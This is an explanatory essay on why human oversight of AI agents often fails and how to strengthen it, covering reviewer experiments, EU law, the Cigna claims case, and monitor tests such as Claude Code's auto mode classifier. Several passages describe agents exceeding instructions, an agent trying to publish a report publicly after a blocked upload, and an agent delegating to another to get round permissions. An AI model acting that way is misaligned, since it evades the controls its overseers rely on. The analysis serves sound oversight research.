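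Their experiment comes closest to the comparison between Robin and the plain log. In it, 813 managers received the same five documents, which contained built-in errors, and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could. One group read that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

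The researchers scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors a manager caught (recall) with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors (precision):

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

A manager who flags eight passages and finds four of ten errors has a recall of 40%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.44.

| | All managers: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Firms with agents on the chart: "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
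|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Asked for further review | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

Across all managers, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. In firms that already listed agents on a chart, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by about 16%. Both components fell, so managers in those firms caught a smaller share of errors, though that share did not necessarily fall by 16%.

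Some accounts of the study leave out this limit. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), published by BCG, the consultancy that employs Wiles's three co-authors, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and says they identified 18% fewer errors. However, HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* correctly states that the label barely mattered to most managers.

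The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the final sample worked at firms that list agents on a chart, each version had only about 60 such managers. Firms choose whether to list agents, so their managers may differ from others in ways the survey missed. Wiles and colleagues checked whether AI use, industry or company size could explain the result, but none reproduced the pattern. That makes the finding more credible, but another experiment should confirm it before anyone treats it as established.

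The descriptions differed in more than the label. In the tool group's description, managers had only recently started using the tool themselves, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. Six months on the team might suggest a good record, which would mix trust based on reliability with trust based on seeming human. However, the human Alex had also been on the team for six months, and that description produced no comparable drop.

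Managers reviewed the work of an AI employee less well than identical work from a person. This is also a problem for the simple explanation that people check an agent's work less because it seems human, since the label "human employee" should then have reduced checking the most. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treated the AI employee as a separate category, neither a tool nor a subordinate.

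Over-trust also fits the other results poorly. Managers in the affected firms asked for another review far more often, although the experiment penalised them for asking if they had already caught most of the errors. Managers who thought ALEX-3 was especially reliable should have been less inclined to ask. Those in the affected firms also assigned less of the responsibility to themselves.

A shift in responsibility explains both results better. In Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026), Wiles says managers seemed to feel that catching an AI employee's errors was not their job, because they could blame the technical team or the executives who had introduced it. HCAMag quotes her as saying that people blame themselves for mistakes in a spreadsheet, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to believe that Steve had made them.

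When researchers ask directly, many people reject this transfer of responsibility. In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), respondents explained their ratings of qualities such as taking ownership of a result. In 59% of their explanations about AI co-workers, they said that accountability had to stay with people. A manager could hold that view and still check ALEX-3's budget less carefully.

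Calling every agent a tool also has drawbacks. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) argues that this label suggests a firm needn't reorganise anything, while "teammate" implies that the agent has a person's stake in the work and so makes it less clear who is accountable. In the affected firms, though, checking was better under the tool label than under the employee label. The experiment also found that the employee label did not make managers keener to adopt AI or to learn how to work with it, so neither benefit offset the weaker checking.

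### Two agents with the same errors

None of these experiments on human-like cues measured how many wrong actions people miss while supervising an agent. The chatbot studies measured ratings, entrusted points and changes of opinion. Wiles and colleagues measured missed errors, but in finished documents, with no agent at work and no irreversible action pending. Anthropic's test of approval prompts and the Magentic-UI studies measured errors people missed while supervising agents, but neither varied how human the agent seemed.

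A direct test would randomly assign reviewers to either Robin or the plain log and plant the same errors among the same actions. Both versions would have to present the same facts in the same order, because a cheerful summary that left out the change of account number would hide evidence as well as seem friendly. If Robin made reviewers reluctant to refuse any action, they would catch fewer of the planted errors and also raise fewer false alarms.

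Reviewers should also estimate how often each agent is right. If they rated Robin as more accurate and caught fewer of its errors, over-trust would be a good explanation. If they rated the agents as equally accurate but still caught fewer of Robin's errors, the cause might be politeness, or a feeling that Robin should answer for its own mistakes.

The test would have to be large. If reviewers caught 45% of errors with the plain log and 38% with Robin, researchers would need about 770 planted errors for each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each error went to a different reviewer. They would need around 3,300 for each if reviewers caught 13.6% with the plain log, the rate in Anthropic's study, and a sixth fewer with Robin. A firm that planted 50 errors per agent could easily see no difference, or its reviewers could by chance catch more of Robin's.

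## Why organisations and laws keep oversight that does not work

The payments firm could plant errors and find out within weeks that its reviewer stops only two wrong actions in ten. It may never run this test, because the reviewer is useful to the firm whatever the catch rate. The firm can name an approver when an auditor asks, tell customers that a person checks everything, and hold someone responsible if a large sum goes missing. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking.

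Checking every action carefully would take twelve reviewers instead of one, and at £30 an hour the extra eleven would cost the firm £1,980 a day. If the firm then stopped eight errors a day instead of two, it would save money only when the average error cost it more than £330. A firm with smaller average losses per error has no financial reason to hire the extra reviewers, but it still has a reason to keep the one reviewer, who costs £180 a day and lets it say that a person approves every payment.

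Managers also see the delays that careful checking causes sooner than they see its benefits. A supplier whose payment is two hours late may phone the same afternoon. If an agent pays an invoice twice, the supplier may say nothing, and the firm may not find out until the end of the year, if ever.

### What a reviewer risks by refusing

A reviewer who refuses a payment has to explain the delay if the payment was correct, and may get little credit if it was wrong, because nothing bad happens. Approving a wrong payment is often safe for the reviewer, since the error may never be discovered. But the reviewer could lose their job if someone traces a serious error back to the approval.

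Suppose a needless refusal causes the reviewer one unit of trouble and a traced error causes 20, but the firm traces only one error in ten. Approving a wrong payment then costs the reviewer two units on average. If *p* is the chance that a payment is wrong, refusing it is the safer choice for the reviewer only when:

2 × *p* > 1 − *p*

This means the reviewer will approve any payment that is less than one-third likely to be wrong. If a wrong payment would lose the firm £5,000 and a needless refusal costs it a £2.50 phone call, the firm would want the reviewer to refuse any payment with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of being wrong. A reviewer who checks a payment carefully and thinks it is 20% likely to be fraudulent may therefore still approve it.

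Harsher punishment for missed errors would make reviewers more willing to flag possible errors, but it would also give them a reason to hide mistakes. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that productivity targets and time pressure can make it rational for officials to defer to a system, especially when the downsides of questioning it outweigh the benefits they expect. The article is an opinion piece drawing on his own experiments, so it can't show how common this is in government offices.

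### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, she argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation behind it.

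One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew then stalled the plane. Many accounts stressed the pilots' mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in those conditions.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a case in Detroit where police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the people who had used it. The chief called the investigation "sloppy", and a detective and a commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that he and the suppliers bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen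 to put such a system into use.

Elish's description fits a payments reviewer with 21.6 seconds per action better than it fits the Detroit officers, who could have investigated further before arresting anyone. The reviewer may not feel responsible, either. In the experiment with an "AI employee", managers at firms that list agents on their organisation charts assigned less of the responsibility to themselves. An employer can keep believing that the reviewer is answerable for errors that the reviewer considers someone else's.

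### "Solely automated" decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. It has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. Article 22 could apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but not normally to one that pays a company's invoice.

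The rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer. Guidance from European data protection authorities, which Green quotes, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", so a clerk who clicks "reject" on every application that the software has marked down does not take those decisions outside the rule. The World Economic Forum article explains that the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data.

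A clerk who rubber-stamps decisions would therefore not satisfy Article 22. The guidance is less clear about a reviewer who reads every case and still misses most of the errors. Green notes that some guidance treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that the decisions are really automated. But frequent agreement, like a high approval rate, proves little, and a careless reviewer could avoid suspicion by overruling a few correct decisions.

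In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited another way around the rule. A lender had refused a person a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore did not keep the score outside Article 22.

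The SCHUFA case began because the rejected applicant asked how the agency had calculated the score, complained to the data protection authority when the answer was incomplete, and then went to court. Someone who never learns that software influenced a decision is unlikely to do any of this.

### The AI Act and Singapore's framework

The EU's AI Act regulates oversight more directly, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that pays suppliers probably falls outside these categories, so the payments firm might have no duty under the Act to supervise it.

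Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies mainly to the provider, the organisation that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

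The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

Article 14 concerns what the system's design makes possible, and neither article requires anyone to measure the share of errors that overseers catch, though oversight that misses most errors is hard to call effective. A bank could buy a well-designed system for assessing loans, appoint a trained employee with the power to overrule it, and give that person 1,000 decisions a day to review. The strongest argument that the bank had broken the law would be that "necessary support" includes enough time.

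The AI Act's provision on automation bias is weaker still, because it only requires awareness of the bias, and people can know about a bias and still show it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act makes the system's provider responsible for enabling this awareness, although working conditions at the organisation using the system also cause the bias. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of only requiring awareness.

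Authorities may have trouble finding nominal oversight. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own compliance, and nobody will report an unnoticed error as a serious incident. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that when firms need to document human oversight, teams often point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, deployers may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each would independently reject 20% of false matches, together they would stop 36%, because either can block the action. That would still be nominal oversight by the counterfactual test. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police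 and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

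Singapore's government published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends limiting what agents can do and deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval. It also warns that people may over-trust a system that has worked reliably. Rubber-stamping would go against this advice, but the framework is voluntary. A firm would not break any rule just by ignoring it, and no regulator would have a duty to check whether it had.

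### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green argues that such rules can do harm as well as fail to help. He examined 41 policies and related documents on human oversight of algorithms in government, from the GDPR to the manuals for risk-scoring software in American courts. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. His argument has five main steps:

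1. **These policies allow governments to use algorithms that would otherwise be too risky, provided that a person oversees them.** In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion.
2. **The person can protect the public only by recognising when the algorithm is wrong and overruling it in those cases.** The power to overrule it is not enough.
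3. **People can't do this reliably.** They follow bad advice and reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often overruled recommendations to release defendants, and many treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust wrong advice more.
4. **Human oversight therefore leaves most of the original risk in place.**
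5. **It also makes the algorithm easier to defend.** Politicians and the public feel safer, and when something goes wrong, agencies and suppliers can blame the official who used the system.

Green concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as a remedy for the harms of algorithms. A good deal of evidence supports his third step, but the evidence is not uniform. He cites a study of child welfare software in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overruled many of the software's errors. Catch rates were also above half in some of the small experiments with approval prompts.

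The fifth step is harder to establish. Green shows that agencies and courts cited human discretion when they defended algorithms, but he can't show that they would have rejected the algorithms without it. But he makes a strong case that their reasoning was confused. Wisconsin's court upheld a sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the COMPAS score. If scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the judge's discretion does not remove the court's worries about their accuracy.

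Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than simply removing the person. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, would be banned. For others, the agency would need evidence that the algorithm is reliable and that officials can oversee it. Researchers would test this with members of the public and then with the officials, and the agency would keep monitoring after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the plan. Green's model for this approval is a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's permission before they use surveillance technology.

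This would move the decision to people who have the power to reject a system, but a city council could approve a technical report without scrutiny as easily as a clerk approves a loan refusal. The process would also take time. Green accepts that algorithms can predict some things more accurately than officials, so during a long delay people might face worse decisions from officials working alone. Developers also update AI agents often, so tests on last year's version may reveal little about this year's. Private firms such as the payments company have no elected body to make the decision.

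The most useful idea in Green's proposal is to presume that human oversight is ineffective until the organisation proves otherwise, whereas existing rules mostly presume that it works. Green's presumption doesn't depend on the public vote.

### Professionals who knew the AI system was biased

The European Commission's own Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The system only gave recommendations and a person made every choice, so the experiment did not involve an AI agent.

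Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third decided without AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans.

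The researchers told participants that relying on the generic system could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed its recommendations as much as the fair system's. Without AI, participants had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair system, but with the generic one it turned into discrimination against women. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians.

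Even when the system gave one applicant a much better grade, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, so blind trust doesn't explain this result. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to follow advice from software as algorithm aversion. The AI Act's requirement to make people aware of automation bias might have changed little, because these participants already knew about the system's bias and mostly didn't defer to it.

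Their incentives also favoured the discriminatory system. It predicted applicants' performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the fair system. Most participants would have earned more by always following whichever system they had. An employer who rewards staff only for picking high performers might create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule AI.

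The experiment measured average patterns in people's choices, so it doesn't show how often they caught discriminatory recommendations. The Joint Research Centre's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination" and recommends that organisations move from relying on individual overseers to a wider system of checks.

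### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American insurer, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A process called PxDx selected the claims, and the doctors could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "We literally click and submit", according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

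PxDx was not an AI agent. Cigna denies that it is even an algorithm and called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors". Nobody can examine a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if the reported speed is right, the doctors could not have noticed most errors that only the record would reveal. The speed doesn't show how many rejections were wrong, since some claims may have been simple to decide.

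The doctors presumably had the necessary medical knowledge, and Cigna involved them for their authority. The company had little financial reason to slow them down. According to Becker's summary of the investigation, the process may have saved Cigna millions of dollars a year when patients didn't appeal. The public learned about the process from journalists who had access to internal documents.

Patients sued, and a federal judge in California made the first major ruling in one of the cases on 31 March 2025. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits, because the patients had not shown which terms of their plans entitled them to payment. He let some of them pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests and competed unfairly. According to Courthouse News, these claims went ahead because Cigna itself required a doctor to evaluate whether care is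 necessary.

Some accounts overstate the ruling. Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* states that the judge found that the company had abused its discretion. But when deciding whether to dismiss a case, a judge only asks whether the patients would have a valid claim if their allegations were true. In Dababneh, Rentsch and Cigna's *Joint Stipulation* (August 2026), the two remaining named patients and the company told the court that they were still gathering evidence. They proposed that the patients ask in late October for permission to represent a wider group, and the existing timetable put the trial in November 2027. At the time of that filing, neither this case nor a similar one in Connecticut had reached a trial on whether the doctors' reviews were adequate.

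### What a named reviewer can still provide

The lawsuit in California also supports a defence of formal oversight. The requirement for a doctor may not have prevented wrong rejections, but it gave patients a way to challenge the process afterwards. Their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, so they could argue that Cigna had broken its word. This claim would have been much harder to bring if the plans had openly left that decision to software. Cigna has also had to produce nearly 2.1 million pages of documents.

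A named reviewer could do something similar at the payments firm. Suppose the reviewer stops two of the day's ten wrong actions, and records who approved each of the others and what evidence they saw. If suppliers complain about six of the remaining eight, and the reviewer has the power to correct them, the firm stops or corrects eight of the ten. The catch rate is still 20%, but customers are much better off than if they had an agent and nobody to call.

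Human review after the event works only if someone notices the error and the firm can undo it. Green objects that a right to such review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. An appeal is also of little use to a supplier that gets its £5,000 back six weeks after going out of business.

Records of human review help only if they show more than the reviewer's name. The time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each case led people to question their reviews. A firm that doesn't record review times may never face such questions.

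Responsibility also has to reach someone who can change the process. A reviewer can explain why they approved a payment and help get the money back, but they usually can't hire more reviewers or slow the agents down. If the firm holds only the reviewer responsible, the manager who set the workload has no reason to change it. The firm could honestly tell customers that this reviewer handles complaints about payments, but not that the reviewer makes sure every payment is right.

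## Which changes can make oversight real

A change can raise a reviewer's catch rate only if it addresses why the reviewer misses errors. Accounting training can help a reviewer who doesn't know the accounting rules, but a rest break won't. Training also won't help a reviewer who has 21.6 seconds to check each action.

| Cause | Changes that address it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Too many actions | Review ordered by risk, limits set beforehand, automated reviewers | Automated reviewers do well on some kinds of error and badly on others |
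| Declining attention, rare errors | Fewer prompts, planted errors, breaks, rotation | Mostly from other kinds of monitoring work |
| Missing knowledge | Specialist reviewers, regular practice without AI | Specialists catch more; little is known about practice |
| Missing evidence | Original records, reports of what an action really did | Small experiments with people, larger tests with AI reviewers |
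| Over-trust | Feedback from planted errors, less human-like design | Mixed |
| Reasons not to refuse | Power to refuse, separate roles, different incentives | Mostly argument |

### Sending the riskiest actions to a person

Suppose software ranks the payments firm's 1,000 daily actions by risk, and the reviewer carefully checks the top 90. A careful check finds 80% of errors, so if those 90 include eight of the ten wrong actions, the reviewer catches 6.4 of them on average. If the ranking is no better than chance, the reviewer catches about 0.7. To catch half of all errors, the reviewer needs the top 90 to include at least 6.25 of the ten on average, about seven times as many as a random 90 would.

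Ranking payments by amount alone is risky, because a fraudster who learns that the firm checks everything above £5,000 can ask for £4,900. A new supplier or a recent change of account number is probably a better warning sign.

A ranking can also stop working without anyone noticing. The reviewer would find fewer errors, as they would if the agents had improved. The firm can tell which has happened by planting errors before the software ranks the actions. If 30 of 50 planted errors never reach the reviewer, the ranking is not working.

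The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile (Madkour, Newman and colleagues, February 2026), from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, recommends matching the level of review to the risk. In its three tiers of escalation, as PPC Land (2026) describes them, automated monitoring handles routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee considers the most critical issues. At the payments firm, software might clear a £90 invoice from a regular supplier, the reviewer might telephone a supplier whose account number had changed, and a committee might decide on a £500,000 transfer.

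Each tier depends on the one below to escalate the right cases. If the software and the reviewer each escalate 80% of the errors that need the committee's attention, and the committee recognises 80% of those it receives, it stops only 51% of all such errors. A fixed rule that sends every very large transfer straight to the committee would avoid the first two losses for those transfers.

To reduce over-trust, the profile also recommends limits on human-like features. It advises organisations that can't see enough of an agent's reasoning to treat the agent as untrusted and confine it with strict outside controls, however good its record. Calling the agent a tool rather than an employee may also help, but in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues the label mattered only in firms that already listed agents on a chart.

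*Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, a Stanford Law School article that promotes a rival set of controls, objects that some of the profile's checkpoints come too late because they depend on how many calls an agent has made or how long it has run unsupervised. An agent could send a fraudulent payment on its third call, before a checkpoint at its hundredth. This is a fair objection to those checkpoints, but the profile also recommends mandatory human review of high-risk actions, which can happen before the harm.

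Claude Code can stop an agent before each tool call, so the article goes too far when it claims that agents don't act in separate steps that allow for checkpoints. The article's own alternative, human authorisation of sensitive actions, also requires being able to stop an agent before it acts.

Its criticism of fixed permissions is stronger. Agents choose tools and delegate work as they go, so an agent that can't make payments might ask another agent that can. Stopping the first agent wouldn't stop the second. The firm therefore needs some limits on the bank account itself, whichever agent is using it.

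### Making fewer and larger decisions

A single limit on what an agent can access can replace hundreds of human decisions about its individual actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes two such limits in Claude Code. The agent can write only to the folder where the user started it and the folders inside, and an optional sandbox separates its commands from the rest of the computer and the network. With these limits, Claude Code needs to ask for permission less often. A companion to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents' risks, including human oversight and, as a separate principle, "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

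The payments firm could have its bank refuse transfers to any account number that the reviewer hasn't confirmed by phoning the supplier. If 20 suppliers change their details each day and each call takes four minutes, the reviewer spends 80 minutes a day on calls. Later payments to those suppliers are safe from forged account numbers unless the call goes wrong. This would also defeat the three-step fraud described earlier, provided the reviewer uses a phone number that the agents can't alter.

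The rule would slow the firm down somewhat when an honest supplier changes banks, and it wouldn't stop duplicate payments. Limits also need upkeep. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation.

Plan approval can't cover what the agent discovers later, but the firm can attach a condition that software enforces, such as "pay only if the account number matches our records". The agent then has to come back to the reviewer when the numbers differ.

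In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people can judge related actions side by side. A reviewer who sees a supplier's new email address, new account number and next payment on one page has a better chance of spotting fraud. But the payment has to wait for the rest of the batch, or the money will be gone before the reviewer looks.

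An experiment with coding agents illustrates the second problem. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent what each command changed so that it can undo harmful changes. In 102 tasks, the agent had to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With YoloFS, harm remained in 35.3% of these tasks, compared with 71.6% when the agent ran without any approval.

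In a second set of 682 tasks, which included leaks of passwords and other secrets, the harm rate was 21.2% with YoloFS and 19.7% without approval. The researchers explain that nobody can take back a credential after the agent has sent it. The agent reviewed its own changes in this test. A person might have judged them better but still couldn't have taken back the credential.

### Planted errors, breaks and practice

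Planted errors can raise a catch rate as well as measure it. Mitchell and colleagues call them canaries and suggest that an employer could give someone who misses them a break, a different task or retraining. Airport security has long used a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices.

Signal detection theory suggests that planting errors would help, because reviewers object more readily when errors are more common. If the firm planted 50 more errors a day, nearly 6% of actions would be wrong. By the earlier formula, the best threshold for a reviewer who counts a miss as no worse than a false alarm would fall from 3.3 to 2.4, and the catch rate would rise from about 10% to about 34%. The reviewer would also refuse about eight correct actions a day instead of fewer than one.

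Real people would probably change less than this, since their thresholds move less than the formula predicts. Carefully checking 50 planted errors would also take 200 of the reviewer's 360 minutes. A firm whose reviewer makes 90 careful checks a day might plant five errors a day instead. Checking those would take 20 minutes a day, and the firm would have a sample of 50 after two working weeks.

Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors instead of the real ones. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. The firm can reduce the problem by varying the errors and basing them on recent real mistakes. It should also tell reviewers that planted errors exist, since they will find out anyway and may otherwise dismiss a real error as a test.

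Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 measures that could support reviewers. Most come from earlier research, often on other kinds of work, and Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of them.

Rotating people between monitoring a task and doing it themselves has some experimental support. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 flight-simulation study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people monitored an automated task while doing others by hand. Those who took over the automated task for ten minutes detected more of the automation's failures after it resumed. A payments firm could have reviewers process a few invoices themselves each day, although approving payments differs a good deal from flying and the benefit may not carry over.

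Mackworth and later researchers found that attention declines during continuous watching, so breaks should help someone who watches an agent run. They may do less for someone who has formed a habit of clicking "approve", because the habit will still be there after the break.

Practice without AI is a plausible way to preserve skills, especially given the fall in detection among the Polish endoscopists, but that study didn't test whether practice would prevent the fall. If the payments reviewer spent one day in ten doing accounts unaided, the firm would lose a tenth of its checking time, which could be reasonable to preserve a skill that takes years to build. It is less certain that having people judge a case before they see the AI system's answer helps, since it failed in the heart-sound experiment but worked in others.

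Mitchell and colleagues describe two measures as new proposals. An employer could track whether reviewers ask for more information as the stakes rise. It could also check whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers show signs of tiredness. Both are worth testing, but employers should not rely on them yet.

Tracking reviewers is also workplace surveillance, as the paper acknowledges, and managers could use the records to judge staff for other purposes. A reviewer who knows that managers measure review time can leave a payment open on the screen without examining it.

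Other measures in the inventory concern how the reviewer's job is set up. A firm can choose reviewers who know the field, stop people from approving work that benefits them, and remove targets that reward fast approval. These measures address problems that rest would not fix. But the agent's user is very often also its reviewer, so separating the roles usually means paying a second person.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

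In auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer takes the place of most approval prompts. Anthropic explains that this mode sorts actions into three groups:

1. **Actions that can't change anything**, such as searching files, go ahead. So do actions covered by a narrow rule that the user has written. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to allow any program to run.
2. **Edits to files inside the project** also go ahead, because programmers can normally review and undo them.
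3. **Everything else**, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier.

The classifier is itself a Claude model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. This keeps out the agent's arguments for a dangerous action and any instructions hidden in a web page, but it also removes useful evidence. If an agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

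The first pass is a quick yes-or-no judgement that favours blocking. In Anthropic's tests, it flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. A second, slower pass reconsiders only the flagged actions. Adding it reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions allowed from 6.6% to 17%.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. In one case at Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do.

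After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns control to a person by going back to ordinary approval prompts. If nobody is available to ask, it stops. If 0.4% of harmless actions are wrongly blocked, 20 blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, so reaching either limit usually suggests that the agent keeps attempting things it shouldn't.

### How much auto mode catches

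The classifier's miss rate depends heavily on what the testers asked it to catch.

| Test | Dangerous or unsafe actions allowed |
|---|---:|
| Commands planted in the study with 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Real cases where an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before changes to the classifier | 12% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after the changes | 7% |
| Ambiguous tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate* | 81% |

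The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true figure for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks, inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tested the improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. These results are better evidence of improvement than the overall fall in the miss rate from 12% to 7%, which includes attacks Anthropic had already seen.

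*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version of auto mode in April 2026, using requests that left the intended target or level of risk unclear. More than a third of the agent's changes never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. Agents sometimes made such edits when their usual command was unavailable. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The researchers chose difficult cases, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's results from ordinary use, but they show that auto mode is weak when the user's instructions are vague.

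Wu, Chen and colleagues also found that an automated reviewer that receives only a command can't always tell what it will do. For example, "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but in a different project it could delete the source code.

With auto mode, agents caused harm in 14.8% of the 682 mixed tasks, compared with 19.7% without approval. Where a tool concealed the harm, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The researchers used other companies' models for the agent and the classifier, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

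The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper. It runs each command in a sealed environment, gives an AI reviewer a short report of what the command changed, and reverses the changes if the reviewer objects. Harm fell to 10.0% in the mixed tasks and 6.9% in those with concealed harm.

In a separate comparison, the same AI reviewer blocked 61.8% of harmless commands when it had no report and 1.0% when it had one. Missing evidence therefore impairs automated reviewers much as it does people. But Caper can't try out a real bank transfer and then undo it, and the researchers didn't test whether their reports would help human reviewers.

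Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

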